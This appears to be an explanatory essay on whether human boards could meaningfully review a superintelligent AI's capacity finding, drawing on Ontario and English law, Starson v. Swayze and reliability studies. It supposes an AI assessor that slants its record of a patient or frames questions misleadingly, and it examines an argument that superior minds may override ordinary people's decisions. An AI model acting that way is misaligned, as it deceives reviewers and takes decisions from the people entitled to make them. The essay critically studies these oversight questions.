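# Whether Humans Can Meaningfully Review a Superintelligence's Finding That Someone Lacks Capacity

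## What a capacity finding is and what reviewing one involves

Decision-making capacity is the legally recognised ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. An adult with capacity may refuse surgery that would save her life, and her doctors must accept the refusal. If she lacks capacity, someone else, usually a relative, makes the final decision. A capacity finding is the conclusion that a person lacks capacity for a named decision. The assessor is whoever reaches that conclusion, in medicine normally the doctor or other professional who proposed the treatment. Because the finding takes away the person's right to decide, the law lets them challenge it before a board or court. This reviewer can confirm or overrule the finding.

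The arrangement assumes that the reviewer can follow what the assessor did. Board members may know less psychiatry than the psychiatrist, but they can ask questions, understand most of the answers and notice when something doesn't make sense. If the assessor were an AI that reasons far better than anyone on the board, it would be far from clear how much weight the board's agreement or disagreement should carry. Any answer has to start with what an assessor must prove today and how a reviewer examines that proof.

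### What the assessor has to prove

Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which covers England and Wales, others must assume that a person has capacity unless someone establishes that she lacks it. They may not treat her as unable to decide until all practicable steps to help her have failed, and they may not do so merely because her decision is unwise. Ontario's *Health Care Consent Act, 1996* contains the same presumption, and anyone may rely on it unless they have reasonable grounds to think the person incapable.

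Capacity is also specific to a decision and a time. In Ontario, a patient may be incapable of deciding about one treatment but capable of deciding about another, or incapable this month and capable the next. A diagnosis alone therefore doesn't establish that someone lacks capacity. Somebody with early dementia may be able to decide whether to have a tooth out but unable to choose between two courses of chemotherapy.

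Clinicians commonly break capacity into four abilities. A structured interview called the MacCAT-T measures each of them, and *Decision-making capacity, distress and decisional conflicts of patients with advanced cancer*, a study in two German hospitals, defines them briefly. Understanding means taking in the information about the treatment. Appreciation means relating that information to one's own situation, including what one's choice would lead to. Reasoning means weighing the alternatives logically, and expressing a choice means stating a decision and keeping to it. A patient may have one ability and lack another. For example, a patient who can explain accurately what gangrene does to a foot but believes that her own blackened foot is healthy has understanding without appreciation.

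Appreciation causes most of the trouble, partly because people measure it in different ways. *Assessment of decisional capacity*, a systematic review of the available tests, found two main methods. Some tests check whether the patient acknowledges the illness and the possible treatments. Others check whether she can anticipate the possible consequences of her decision, and several do both. The choice of method matters because a patient who denies being ill may still be able to describe what could happen if she stops her medication.

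Ontario's statutory test, set out in section 4(1), has two parts. The person must be able to understand the information relevant to the decision, and "able to appreciate the reasonably foreseeable consequences of a decision or lack of decision". Reasoning and expressing a choice are not separate requirements. The test is of ability, so a patient who has the facts wrong because nobody explained them properly has not failed it.

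The English test, in the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, is longer. Under section 2, a person lacks capacity if she cannot make the decision at the material time because of a permanent or temporary impairment of, or disturbance in, the functioning of the mind or brain. Under section 3, she is unable to decide if she cannot understand the relevant information, cannot retain it, cannot use or weigh it, or cannot communicate her decision by any means. Retaining the information briefly can be enough, and so can understanding it when it is explained in simple language or with pictures. The relevant information includes the foreseeable consequences of deciding either way, or of not deciding.

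The drafters of the English list deliberately left out the word "appreciation", but courts use the concept in practice. *Applying decision-making capacity criteria in practice*, an analysis of court judgments under the Act, sorted the reasons behind rulings on capacity into nine main categories, of which appreciation was the largest.

*Euthanasia and assisted suicide for people with an intellectual disability*, a study of Dutch cases, points out that impairment lies on a continuum but the verdict is all or nothing, so someone has to judge where the line falls. This is true of every version of the test, and it means that two assessors could agree on every observation about a patient and still reach opposite findings.

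Two recent Ontario cases show where judges have drawn the line on appreciation. In *Julius v. Klukach* (2025), the Ontario Superior Court of Justice heard the appeal of Julius Ohenhen, a 52-year-old man with a history of schizophrenia who wanted to stop taking an antipsychotic that made him drowsy and nauseous. His psychiatrist conceded that he understood the information. The board still held that he could not appreciate the consequences of stopping, because he blamed his old crimes on youth instead of illness and took the drug mainly to keep the police away. Justice Akazaki overturned the finding. Ohenhen planned to reduce the dose gradually with medical help and had testified that he would go back on the drug if his symptoms returned, so he plainly saw that the plan could fail. The judge thought a relapse was even probable, but the question was whether Ohenhen could appreciate that risk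 at the time of the hearing.

Darrell Bruder lost a similar appeal in the same court three months later (*Bruder v. Malka*, 2026). He too understood the information, but according to Canadian Lawyer's summary, the board had found that he could not recognise that his condition was affecting him at all, and so could not apply what he knew to his own case. Bruder also objected that his psychiatrist had last formally assessed him seven days before the hearing. The judge accepted the gap because months of consistent clinical notes, some only days old, supported the same conclusion.

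### How a challenge runs in Ontario

Ontario is a useful example because a specialist tribunal, the Consent and Capacity Board, hears challenges to capacity findings, and the statute sets a timetable for most of the steps.

The process starts when a health practitioner proposes a treatment and forms the opinion that the patient is incapable of deciding about it. This opinion moves the decision to a substitute but does not authorise the treatment. The substitute is chosen from a statutory list that runs from a guardian through a spouse or partner to more distant relatives, with a public official as the last resort. The substitute must follow any applicable wish that the patient expressed while capable and at least 16 years old. If there is no such wish, or it is impossible to comply with, the substitute must decide according to the patient's best interests.

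What a patient is told about her right to object depends on where she is. Under Ontario's Regulation 741 (1990), if a doctor finds a psychiatric inpatient incapable with respect to treatment of a mental disorder, the patient gets written notice and a rights adviser must promptly meet her. The adviser explains the finding and the right to challenge it, and on request helps her apply and find a lawyer. There are exceptions, including for emergencies. Patients elsewhere get only the information specified in the guidelines of the practitioner's profession.

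If a patient says she intends to apply to the Board, the practitioner must hold off treatment for 48 hours. Once she has applied, the practitioner must wait for the Board's decision, and then for the end of any appeal, unless there is an emergency or a court orders otherwise. The hearing takes place before one, three or five members and must begin within seven days unless the parties agree to postpone it. The patient and the practitioner are both parties and may see the documents beforehand. If the patient has no lawyer, the Board may have one arranged, and the law then treats her as able to instruct that lawyer even if she has been found incapable of deciding about her treatment. The Consent and Capacity Board's *Applying for a Review of Capacity to Make Decisions* explains to patients that each side may call witnesses, and that the parties and the members may all question them.

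The practitioner must prove on a balance of probabilities that the patient is incapable, so the patient wins if the evidence is evenly balanced. The Supreme Court of Canada confirmed this rule in *Starson v. Swayze* (2003), and England uses the same standard under section 2 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*. The Board may substitute its own opinion for the practitioner's, and it must give its decision within a day of the hearing's end. The Board gives written reasons only if a party asks for them within 30 days, and it then has four business days to produce them. If it confirms the finding, the patient normally cannot apply again about the same or a similar treatment for six months.

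Either side can appeal to the Superior Court of Justice on law, fact or both. The court may hear new evidence and replace the Board's opinion with its own. Judges decide questions of law for themselves, but on the facts, and on how the law applies to them, they generally intervene only for a "palpable and overriding" error. The evidence about a person's mind therefore gets one full examination, at the Board, within a week or two.

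Carolino (2025), in *Ontario Court of Appeal says psychiatrist's incapacity finding did not breach patient's rights*, gives the dates for one real case. A psychiatrist found a patient incapable on 26 May 2023, and a rights adviser saw him the same day. The patient first declined a review, but changed his mind on 30 May and applied on 2 June. The Board held a hearing on 9 June and confirmed the finding on 14 June, twelve days after he applied. The Superior Court dismissed his appeal in February 2025, and the Court of Appeal dismissed a further appeal that October, more than two years after the Board's decision.

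### Putting an AI in the assessor's place

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that reasons far better than the best humans in nearly every field. Because none exists, conclusions about a superintelligent assessor must be extrapolated from the nearest evidence, which comes from capacity law, current AI systems and experiments in which weaker judges oversee stronger systems.

No legal system appears to let an AI make a binding capacity finding either. In Ontario the finding has to come from a health practitioner, whom the Health Care Consent Act defines as a member of a regulated health profession's college or of a prescribed category of persons. Software does not obviously fit either description. A doctor there could ask an AI for advice, but only the doctor's opinion would have legal effect. Researchers have begun to test that kind of advice. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for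 AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment*, Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial chatbots summaries of 234 cases that Turkish courts had referred to a hospital, and compared the answers with the recommendations of its medical boards. The chatbots did not influence any real case. In Türkiye even the medical boards only advise the courts, which make the decision.

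The capability gap is the difference in reasoning ability between assessor and reviewer. A similar gap already exists when a lay board member listens to a psychiatrist, but it is mostly a gap in knowledge, which the psychiatrist can narrow by explaining. A reviewer might hear a superintelligence's explanation and still be unable to tell whether it is a good one.

A review is meaningful if it overrules wrong findings at a higher rate than right ones, on grounds the reviewer can state. If ten of 100 findings are wrong, and a board overrules six of those ten along with nine of the 90 right ones, it has overruled more right findings than wrong ones. It still passes, because it overruled 60 per cent of the wrong findings and only 10 per cent of the right ones. A board that overruled one finding in five at random would fail, however independent it looked from outside, because it would overrule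 right and wrong findings at the same rate. The requirement of stated grounds excludes a board that identifies errors by a hunch it cannot put into words, since neither the parties nor an appeal court could examine the hunch.

Deference means accepting a finding because of who made it, without grounds of one's own. It can be a sensible policy. If an assessor is right 99 times in 100, a board that always defers to it will be too, which may be better than the board would do by thinking for itself. But then the hearing adds nothing, and a person wrongly found to lack capacity goes through a review that could not have helped her.

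### The case of Ms A

In an invented case, an AI predicts that Ms A, who is 61, will develop dementia and that a brain implant would prevent it. She refuses the implant. The AI finds that she cannot appreciate the consequences of refusing and cites 40 premises in support.

Suppose she lives under Ontario's rules with one change, that an AI's finding has the legal force of a practitioner's. The implant would count as treatment, since the statutory definition includes preventive measures. A rights adviser would have to visit her only if she were a psychiatric inpatient and the implant were a treatment for a mental disorder. Otherwise, she might have to find the application form herself. Once she applied, the implant would have to wait, the hearing would normally begin within a week, and whoever answered for the AI would carry the burden of proof. On the reasoning in Ohenhen's case, she would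 have to be able to see that refusing the implant might turn out badly for her, but she would not have to agree that dementia is coming or that the implant is a good idea.

If the Board confirmed the finding, Ms A's substitute would make the choice. If Ms A had clearly said earlier, while capable, that she never wanted a device in her brain, the substitute would have to follow that wish. Otherwise, the substitute would have to weigh her values and other wishes against the implant's likely benefit and harm, and the main evidence of benefit would be the AI's own prediction.

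## Which parts of the finding a human can judge

The AI's conclusion that Ms A cannot appreciate the consequences of refusing the implant combines recorded facts, predictions, a reading of the legal test, and a value judgement about how much ability is enough. Better reasoning gives an assessor a large advantage with the predictions, but less of one than might be expected with the other parts, and sometimes none.

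### Sorting Ms A's finding

Suppose that 24 of the AI's 40 premises are facts on the record, such as Ms A's age, the results of her scans and what she answered when the AI asked why she was refusing. The AI may notice things in a scan that no radiologist would, and it may be better at choosing what to ask her, but a board member doesn't need great intelligence to confirm what she said. If the AI reports that she said she would rather take her chances, the board member can play the recording.

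Another 13 premises are predictions, for example that she will develop dementia within ten years, that the implant would prevent it, and that the surgery is unlikely to harm her. The AI's superior reasoning does give it more authority on these premises, provided its past predictions have been accurate. A board member who believes the AI has overestimated the risk, based only on a feeling, is probably wrong.

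Claims about what Ms A is able to do are also predictions, though they don't look like it. If she is unable to relate the risk to herself, and hasn't merely failed to do so, then she still wouldn't manage it if someone explained the risk more clearly or spoke to her on a better day. An AI might judge that very well.

Two premises are interpretations of the law. One is that a person can appreciate the consequences of refusing only if she accepts that they are likely. Ohenhen's case suggests otherwise, since the judge asked whether he could see that his plan might fail and didn't require him to share his psychiatrist's pessimism. An AI's reading of the law wouldn't bind anyone, even if the AI knew every reported case and could forecast a court's ruling better than any lawyer. A court's interpretation prevails because of the court's office, even if the people appearing before it are more intelligent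 than the judge.

The last premise is that Ms A's ability, whatever its exact level, is too low. No test result can establish this. Raising the threshold protects more people from harm they couldn't foresee, but it also takes decisions away from more people who could have made them. The AI could estimate how many people each threshold would affect, and a reviewer should take those estimates into account. But a reviewer can't work out from them how many refusals it is acceptable to override wrongly in order to prevent one case of dementia. Philosophers disagree about whether such questions have correct answers. If there are correct answers, a superintelligence might be more likely to find them, but it would still need a further justification for imposing them on Ms A.

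### How the judges took a finding apart in Starson v. Swayze

The Supreme Court of Canada had to separate claims of these kinds in *Starson v. Swayze*. Scott Starson had no formal training in physics, but he had published physics papers, including one with a Stanford professor, and physicists let him use the title "Professor" as a mark of respect. Since 1985 he had also been in and out of psychiatric hospitals in the United States and Canada, mostly with a diagnosis of bipolar disorder. In 1998 he was in an Ontario hospital after a verdict that he was not criminally responsible for making death threats. The Ontario Review Board, a separate tribunal that supervises people with that verdict, had ordered him detained for 12 months.

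His psychiatrists proposed antipsychotics, mood stabilisers and other drugs. Starson refused them all, saying that every drug he had tried had dulled his thinking and kept him from physics, and that becoming normal "would be worse than death for me". His psychiatrist found him incapable of making the decision. In January 1999 a Consent and Capacity Board panel of a psychiatrist, a lawyer and a community member confirmed the finding. Justice Molloy of the Superior Court overturned it later that year. The Court of Appeal unanimously upheld her decision in 2001, and the Supreme Court upheld it by six votes to three in 2003. So judges without psychiatric training rejected the view of two psychiatrists and a specialist tribunal.

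The Board's two grounds were that Starson's denial of his disorder was "almost total" and that he failed to appreciate the benefits of treatment and the risk of getting worse without it. Justice Major, writing for the majority, found mistakes in both grounds.

Several were failures of evidence. Starson had told the Board that he had shown the symptoms of what psychiatrists call mania, that his mental problems were not resolved, and that he would stay in hospital for therapy even if he were free to leave. One of the psychiatrists, Dr Swayze, took his remark that "only you people say I have an illness" to mean that he had no awareness of his condition, but it showed only that he rejected the word. The Board had also concluded that he didn't appreciate that his condition might worsen, though nobody at the hearing had asked him about it. The majority also saw no evidence that the drugs were likely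 to help him. Dr Swayze thought it unclear whether they would bring him to a normal level of functioning. The other psychiatrist, Dr Posner, said that only about 60 per cent of patients on antipsychotics respond well to a new one, and nothing showed that Starson would be among them.

Elsewhere the Board speculated about the benefits of treatment. It counted better prospects before the Ontario Review Board as one benefit, but that tribunal applied a different legal test, and neither the Board nor Dr Swayze had received its reasons for its existing order. The Board suggested that Starson might return to his scientific work, although the evidence was that medication had stopped that work. The majority also found little support for the claim that his illness was getting worse. Dr Posner believed it was, partly because Starson had published nothing for three or four years and other psychiatrists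 thought him more irritable than before. Dr Swayze expected the illness to be chronic, but in the majority's reading he never said it was getting worse.

The remaining mistakes concerned the legal question. The Board inferred from Starson's failure to appreciate consequences that he was unable to appreciate them, without asking what had caused the failure. For instance, neither psychiatrist had discussed with him how refusing treatment might affect the Ontario Review Board's later decisions, so his silence on the matter did not show that he was unable to appreciate it. The majority also held that the Board had let its view of his best interests influence its decision. The Board began its reasons by saying that it viewed his situation "with great sadness", and later wrote that his disorder had devastated his life, although Starson thought his life was generally very happy.

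The judges could do all this without knowing more psychiatry than the psychiatrists, because anyone can search a transcript and find that no one asked a particular question. The court's rules divided authority similarly. The judges owed the Board no deference on the meaning of the statute. When they reviewed whether the evidence met the test, they asked only whether the Board's conclusion was reasonable, because Board members gain experience with such cases and see the witnesses in person. Justice Major adopted an earlier court's description of this attitude as "respectful attention, though not submission".

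*Starson* is good evidence that lay judges can tell whether an assessor answered the right question, but not that they could find the mistakes of an assessor who leaves no obvious gaps. The Board's mistakes were plain on the record, and an AI far more capable than the Board would presumably remember to ask Starson whether he might get worse.

### Why three judges disagreed

Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin and two colleagues would have restored the Board's finding. She agreed with the majority about the legal test and about how far a court should defer. She also agreed that a patient may reject his diagnosis and refuse a treatment that would be good for him. But she objected that the majority had reweighed evidence that was the Board's to weigh.

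The Chief Justice took the Board's phrase "almost total" denial to mean that Starson admitted to difficulties but not to a disorder relevant to the proposed treatment. Both psychiatrists had testified to that. Dr Swayze had also reported that when he tried to discuss the drugs, Starson told him that they had no benefits and that rejecting them carried no risk, a belief that would make it hard to weigh risks and benefits. She thought that asking Starson about deterioration would have been pointless, since he expected his life without treatment to be "even better than it was before" and called longer detention "a hypothetical situation that will not occur". The Board had expressed its sadness before it turned to the legal criteria, and she took it for ordinary concern.

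The judges even disagreed about one of Starson's statements. He had said that 13 years earlier he had mental problems that were almost impossible to handle, but that mental illness was not their cause. The majority relied on the first half as an admission that something was wrong, while the Chief Justice relied on the second half as a denial. Nobody disputed his words, and both sides accepted that he had to be able to recognise that his condition affected him. They disagreed about whether this much recognition was enough. They also differed about what the psychiatrists' evidence showed, and a better reader of the record might have settled some of that. But it isn't obvious that greater intelligence on either side would have settled how much recognition the law should require.

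### What happened to Starson

He remained in hospital after he won. In *Medicine and the Law*, a public lecture given in February 2005, McLachlin (2005) noted that the Ontario Review Board had extended his detention again two months earlier. She called it a "cruel paradox" that the freedom to refuse medication could end in confinement and continued illness, and asked, "Is this true autonomy?"

By then his health was failing. He had come to believe that if he ate or drank too much, someone would torture his son, who did not exist. Solomon, O'Reilly and colleagues report in *Treatment Delayed* that his weight fell to 118 pounds (54 kilograms) and he was so dehydrated that his kidneys were close to failing. His psychiatrist again found him incapable, and in the spring of 2005 the Consent and Capacity Board confirmed the finding. His substitute consented, and after he had spent nearly seven years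 in detention without treatment, the hospital gave him the antipsychotics his doctors had first proposed. By August he was much better in body and mind.

Starson's later decline is poor evidence that the majority was wrong. The question was whether he could appreciate the risks in January 1999, six years before the decline, and a capable person can take a risk that turns out badly.

It does reflect on the predictions. His doctors had warned that he would probably get worse without treatment, and they had been hopeful about the newer drugs. The majority found little evidence for the warning and none that the drugs were likely to help, but the doctors turned out to be right about both. A judge could fairly answer that the court had to rule on the evidence before it, and that one patient's history is a small sample. Still, the judges were well placed to ask which legal test the Board had applied,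 and much less so to doubt the psychiatrists' predictions. They would have had even less reason to doubt predictions from an AI with an excellent record.

Success like Starson's was also rare. O'Reilly, Solomon and colleagues (2009), in *An Exchange of Views on What Constitutes Reasonable Review of Treatment Capacity*, searched for every reported Ontario case between 1990 and 2004 in which a court had upheld a psychiatric patient's refusal of treatment. They found six. The court had overturned a confirmed finding of incapacity in only two. In the other four, the patient had refused treatment earlier, while capable. Four of the six patients eventually received medication over their objections, after years in detention. The researchers proposed starting treatment as soon as the Board confirms a finding, while any court appeal continues.

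That proposal was for patients in involuntary detention, who lose their liberty while they wait. It would suit Ms A badly because she is not detained, and because having a device removed from her brain would be harder than stopping tablets after a successful appeal.

### Whether facts and values come apart

Someone might object that the sorting is artificial, because nobody can judge appreciation without relying on values. An assessor has to decide what counts as a benefit before deciding whether a patient appreciates the benefits of a treatment. Starson and his psychiatrist more or less agreed that the drugs were meant to slow his brain down. The psychiatrist saw this as a return to the normal range, while Starson saw it as losing the one thing he cared about. The Board described his objection as a dislike of side effects, but the majority pointed out that he mainly objected to the drugs'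 intended purpose. More research on antipsychotics could not have shown whether Starson or his psychiatrist was right.

Wildeman warns in *The Supreme Court of Canada at the Limits of Decisional Capacity* that when an assessor's values differ sharply from the patient's, the assessor may fail to see the patient's reasons as reasons at all. Any finding of incapacity could therefore mean either that the patient had no recognisable reasons or that the assessor didn't recognise them. A superintelligence's greater capability might relieve this problem, if it understood Ms A's reasons better than she does, or aggravate it, if it modelled her so thoroughly as a set of symptoms that it saw her reasons only as symptoms. Both possibilities are guesses, since nobody has observed such an assessor.

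Stephen State, replying to O'Reilly and colleagues, argued that values decided Starson's second hearing as well. Starson had long maintained that he would rather die than become normal, so State suggested that a Board concerned only with his capacity to choose might have let him die. State was glad that it hadn't, but thought it had brought in best interests "in the guise of lost capacity". His argument has some merit, but it overlooks why Starson was starving. Starson had stopped eating to protect a child who didn't exist. That was a mistake of fact, and valuing physics above health doesn't explain it. Ontario law also treats earlier wishes as a separate question from capacity. They matter when a substitute has to decide for an incapable person, and a doctor who thinks the substitute has misapplied them can ask the Board to rule. The Board could therefore find Starson incapable in 2005 without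 deciding that his old preference was bad.

Judgements of appreciation mix facts and values, but a reviewer can often find out which of them a finding depends on. In Ms A's case, the Board could ask the AI whether she would have capacity if she accepted all its predictions but still refused because she dreads having a device in her brain more than dementia. If the AI would still call her incapable, its finding doesn't depend on whether she grasps the predictions. It may well depend on a view about what a sensible person would choose, which a capacity assessor shouldn't impose. If the AI would call her capable, the dispute is about whether she can't take in the predictions or simply doesn't believe them, and the Board should look at the evidence on that.

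The method can miss value judgments that the assessor makes earlier, when choosing what to record. Suppose the AI logged every sentence in which Ms A sounded confused and left out the ones in which she was careful. All 24 of its facts would be true, but the list would be slanted, and a reviewer who confirmed the facts one at a time would not notice.

### Could a superior mind find everyone incapable?

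Daniel Wikler, a philosopher who works on medical ethics, argued in a chapter of the book *Human Enhancement* that people with enhanced intelligence could be entitled to treat ordinary adults as incompetent. *Future Incompetence* (Hanson, 2009) quotes the central passages of the argument.

Wikler starts from the premise that competence depends partly on surroundings. People with mild or even moderate intellectual disabilities may get along well on certain farms but be unable to cope in a city. Wikler observes that the majority arranges society to suit itself. As the majority becomes more able, it makes life more complicated, and people who once managed no longer can. Wikler also assumes that society may restrict the choices of people who cannot manage, to protect them from serious or irreversible harm. Humane societies already do this, while leaving people as much freedom as they think safe.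 Wikler adds that nobody believes in a natural right to self-determination strong enough to forbid every arrangement that disadvantages the less able.

If some people enhanced their intelligence and others didn't, ordinary adults would be in the position that people with intellectual disabilities are in today. Wikler says the enhanced would be within their rights to take away everyone else's rights for humanitarian reasons. He asks whether ordinary people would have a real complaint, or would only be learning what the other side of the arrangement is like. Hanson treats the argument as a test for paternalists. If they believe that a superior mind justifies ruling other people's lives, they should be ready to accept the same treatment from minds superior to their own.

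Wikler was writing about enhanced humans. With a superintelligent AI in their place, his argument would imply that Ms A lacks capacity for much the same reason everyone else does. A hearing would then be pointless, because the members of the Board would lack capacity too.

One reply is that capacity depends on meeting a fixed threshold, not on comparison with the assessor. Suppose the ability to decide about a brain implant could be scored, and an ordinary adult scores 50. Under a fixed threshold of 30, everyone who scores at least 30 has the same right to decide for herself. A threshold set at 60 per cent of the assessor's own score is also 30 when the assessor is an ordinary human. But if an AI that scores 500 takes over the assessment, that threshold rises to 300 and no human passes, so Ms A would lose her right to decide although nothing about her had changed.

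On its face, Ontario law uses a fixed threshold, because the statutory test does not refer to the assessor's abilities. In *Starson*, Justice Major wrote that a patient has the required ability if he appreciates the treatment's purpose, benefits and risks, the alternatives, and the likely result of going without it, even if he weighs these things differently from his doctor. Starson's brilliance gave him no special right to refuse treatment, and Dr Posner suspected that it made his delusions more elaborate.

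Two difficulties remain. The first is the phrase "reasonably foreseeable". A superintelligence might foresee consequences of refusing the implant that no human could have worked out. If Ms A had to be able to appreciate all of those, the threshold would rise with the assessor's intelligence, even if the statute stayed the same. A court could prevent this by reading the phrase to mean what an ordinary person could foresee with a proper explanation. The choice between these readings is a legal question, so the AI's opinion would carry no special weight. A reviewer might also test the AI's standard on ordinary adults to see whether they would fail it too.

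A fixed threshold doesn't remove the other difficulty, which is the one Wikler raises. In his argument, people become incompetent because their surroundings get harder, not merely because somebody cleverer is looking at them. If medicine, insurance and banking came to assume that everyone had an AI to help them understand these services, many adults might be unable to make decisions that their parents made without help, even if the threshold stayed the same.

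The best answer to this is probably that the intelligence that complicates the choice can also explain it. English law already requires all practicable steps to help a person decide, and a superintelligence could take many. If it can work through 40 premises about Ms A's brain but can't make her choice clear to her, the reviewer has reason to ask how hard it tried. Wikler's premise about surroundings can also be challenged. An able majority usually arranges society to suit itself, but that doesn't show it is entitled to do so and then count other people's difficulties against them.

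### Knowing better and having the right to decide

Even if the AI were right about everything, including the value of the implant to Ms A, that alone wouldn't justify letting it decide. In *Democratic Authority*, the political philosopher David Estlund (2008) calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to think that people must obey someone just because that person knows best. He is arguing against rule by the wise, though he doesn't deny that some people know more about politics than others. He holds that authority needs a justification that all reasonable people could accept, and that they could reasonably disagree about who the wise are.

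Medicine already works on the same principle. A surgeon's superior knowledge of gangrene gives her no right to amputate a capable patient's foot. If the patient lacks capacity, the decision goes to a substitute, and the surgeon's knowledge still doesn't entitle her to make it. Estlund's argument protects Ms A from an AI that would overrule her because it knows better, but it doesn't show that she has capacity, and someone in a delirium does need another person to decide. The argument does mean that the AI can't offer its superior knowledge as proof that she lacks capacity. If knowing less than the assessor were enough, every disagreement between them would end in a finding against her, and the AI's expertise would give it authority over her after all.

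Rost (2026) raises a different worry, that accountability presupposes roughly comparable minds. This is plausible, because holding someone to account means demanding an answer and judging whether it is good enough, and a reviewer may be unable to judge the answers of a mind far above her own. The problem is serious for the prediction that Ms A will develop dementia, where the Board might have little to rely on except the AI's past record. It is less serious when the Board asks whether the AI mistook disbelief for inability, because the Board only has to understand the legal test and see which test the AI applied. On the question of how much ability is enough, people are accountable to one another and their minds are comparable, but an AI could still frame the question in a misleading way.

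## How reliable the assessor is when no agreed answer exists

People often have to trust experts whose reasoning they can't follow, usually because those experts have a good track record. A beginner doesn't know why a chess program gives up its queen, but can see that the program nearly always wins. If the AI that assessed Ms A had a record like that, the Board could reasonably give its finding a lot of weight without understanding all 40 premises. But a track record requires results that show whether the findings were right, and capacity findings hardly ever produce any.

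Medical diagnosis can be scored against agreed answers. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) describes a test of Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO on case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system diagnosed up to 85 per cent of them correctly, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians. Because each case comes with a diagnosis, a layperson can confirm the AI's lead by counting the correct answers.

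An assessment of Ms A's capacity can't be checked against a known correct answer. If she keeps refusing the implant, it will eventually become clear whether she develops dementia, but nothing that happens later will show what she was able to appreciate on the day she refused, just as Starson's decline did not show what he had been able to appreciate.

MacIntyre, Cockerill and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical considerations for the use of artificial intelligence*, accept that nobody can draw conclusions about the validity of a single capacity assessment without an independent standard. They also hope that AI will make assessments more accurate, and ask when a doctor should override a model that has proved more accurate than ordinary practice. Without an independent standard, it is hard to see how anyone would prove that a model is more accurate. Researchers who design capacity tests face the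 same problem and, as *Assessment of decisional capacity* notes, often compare the test's results with the judgement of experts instead. The value of that comparison depends first on whether the experts agree.

### How often human assessors agree

A plain percentage exaggerates agreement, because two assessors will sometimes agree by luck. If each of two doctors declared a random 90 per cent of patients capable, without meeting any of them, they would still agree about 82 per cent. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

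kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. *Mental capacity in psychiatric patients* (Okai, Owen and colleagues, 2007) follows a common convention in which 0.4 to 0.6 is moderate, 0.6 to 0.8 is substantial and anything higher is almost perfect.

In *Reliability of mental capacity assessments in psychiatric in-patients*, Cairns, Maddock and colleagues (2005) tested whether two researchers would agree about the capacity of 55 newly admitted patients at the Maudsley Hospital in London. The researchers interviewed each patient separately, one to seven days apart, using the MacCAT-T and an ordinary clinical interview, then judged whether the patient could make a decision about treatment. One found that 24 patients lacked capacity and the other found that 25 did. They agreed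 about 50 of the 55, or 91 per cent. Given how often each found incapacity, they would have agreed on about 51 per cent by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore (0.91 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or 0.82.

That figure is impressive, but it is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. If there was a right answer about every patient, and nobody's condition changed between the interviews, then one of the two researchers was wrong about each of the five disputed patients, which makes at least five mistakes in 110 verdicts. Both researchers could also have been wrong about some of the 50 patients they agreed on, so the true number of mistakes could be much higher.

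Assessors who share a bias can agree closely and still be wrong. Four senior clinicians also judged the Maudsley patients from transcripts. When they met with the researchers to discuss the disputed cases, the group concluded that there was probably a bias towards finding patients capable if they agreed to treatment.

Agreement also depends on which patients the assessors see. In *Consistency of physician judgments of capacity to consent in mild Alzheimer's disease* (1997), five physicians experienced in assessing people with dementia watched videotaped interviews with 16 healthy older people and 29 people with mild Alzheimer's disease, without knowing who had the diagnosis. Their agreement was 98 per cent for the healthy group but 56 per cent for the patients, with a kappa of 0.14 for the patients, statistically indistinguishable from chance. Many people with mild Alzheimer's are probably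 close to the line between capacity and incapacity, whereas psychiatric inpatients are likely to include more people who are clearly on one side of it.

Agreement also depends on the method of assessment. Okai and colleagues, whose review left out dementia, found a median kappa of 0.81 in five studies where the assessors used the same interview. In six others, which compared a researcher's structured assessment with a clinician's judgement, the median was 0.45, and the clinicians always found fewer patients incapable. The lower figure is probably closer to everyday practice. Karneboge, von Boehn and Haberstroh (2025), in *Standardization of criteria in MacCAT‐T and MacCAT‐CR for monoclonal anti–beta‐amyloid antibodies*, report that only 4 per cent of psychiatrists use tools such as the MacCAT-T. Even if all assessors used a tool, those using different tools might still disagree. Gurrera,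 Karel and colleagues (2007), in *Agreement Between Instruments for Rating Treatment Decisional Capacity*, applied three tools to 79 people with mild to moderate dementia and found only fair agreement about overall capacity, one step below moderate.

Most of the unreliability seems to arise after assessors have scored the patient's answers, when someone has to choose the cut-off for capacity. In *The Greek version of the MacArthur competence assessment tool for treatment*, three psychiatrists scored 39 inpatients almost identically on the four abilities. In *Assessing the Competence of Persons With Alzheimer's Disease in Providing Informed Consent*, researchers applied two cut-offs to the same 37 patients, who were deciding whether to take part in research. Of these, 31 failed on at least one ability when the cut-off was based on healthy people's scores, and 23 did when it was based on expert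 judgement.

The Maudsley clinicians also disagreed about appreciation. Lenient clinicians thought even a temporary glimpse of insight showed that a patient could apply the information to himself, while strict ones thought any significant wavering showed that he couldn't. They discussed the two most divided cases and still weren't unanimous. An AI can't be more accurate than the clinicians on cases like these in any ordinary sense, because they disagreed about what to count as capacity, not about what the patient had said.

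### Three chatbots and a Turkish medical board

The best evidence so far on AI and capacity findings is Aydogan and colleagues' study of 234 Turkish court cases, which uses human judgement as its reference. Between 2018 and 2024, a hospital board of specialists in forensic medicine, psychiatry and neurology in Ordu examined each person and recommended one of five outcomes. The researchers gave ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet a summary of each case without the board's conclusions, along with the relevant articles of the Turkish Civil Code.

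The question is broader than the one in Ms A's case because guardianship covers a person's affairs generally, not a single treatment. Article 405 imposes full guardianship on people who can't manage their affairs because of mental illness or deficiency. Article 408 lets people who can't manage because of age, disability or serious illness request guardianship for themselves. Article 429 provides a legal adviser for people who need less protection. The table shows how often each model chose the same outcome as the board.

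| Board's recommendation | Cases | Gemini 3 Pro | ChatGPT-5.2 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full guardianship (Article 405) | 154 | 95.5% | 97.4% | 92.9% |
| Guardianship on request (Article 408) | 27 | 29.6% | 29.6% | 22.2% |
| Legal adviser (Article 429) | 18 | 77.8% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| No guardianship | 34 | 94.1% | 91.2% | 97.1% |
| All cases, including one under Article 406 | 234 | 86.3% | 82.5% | 79.5% |
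| Kappa | | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

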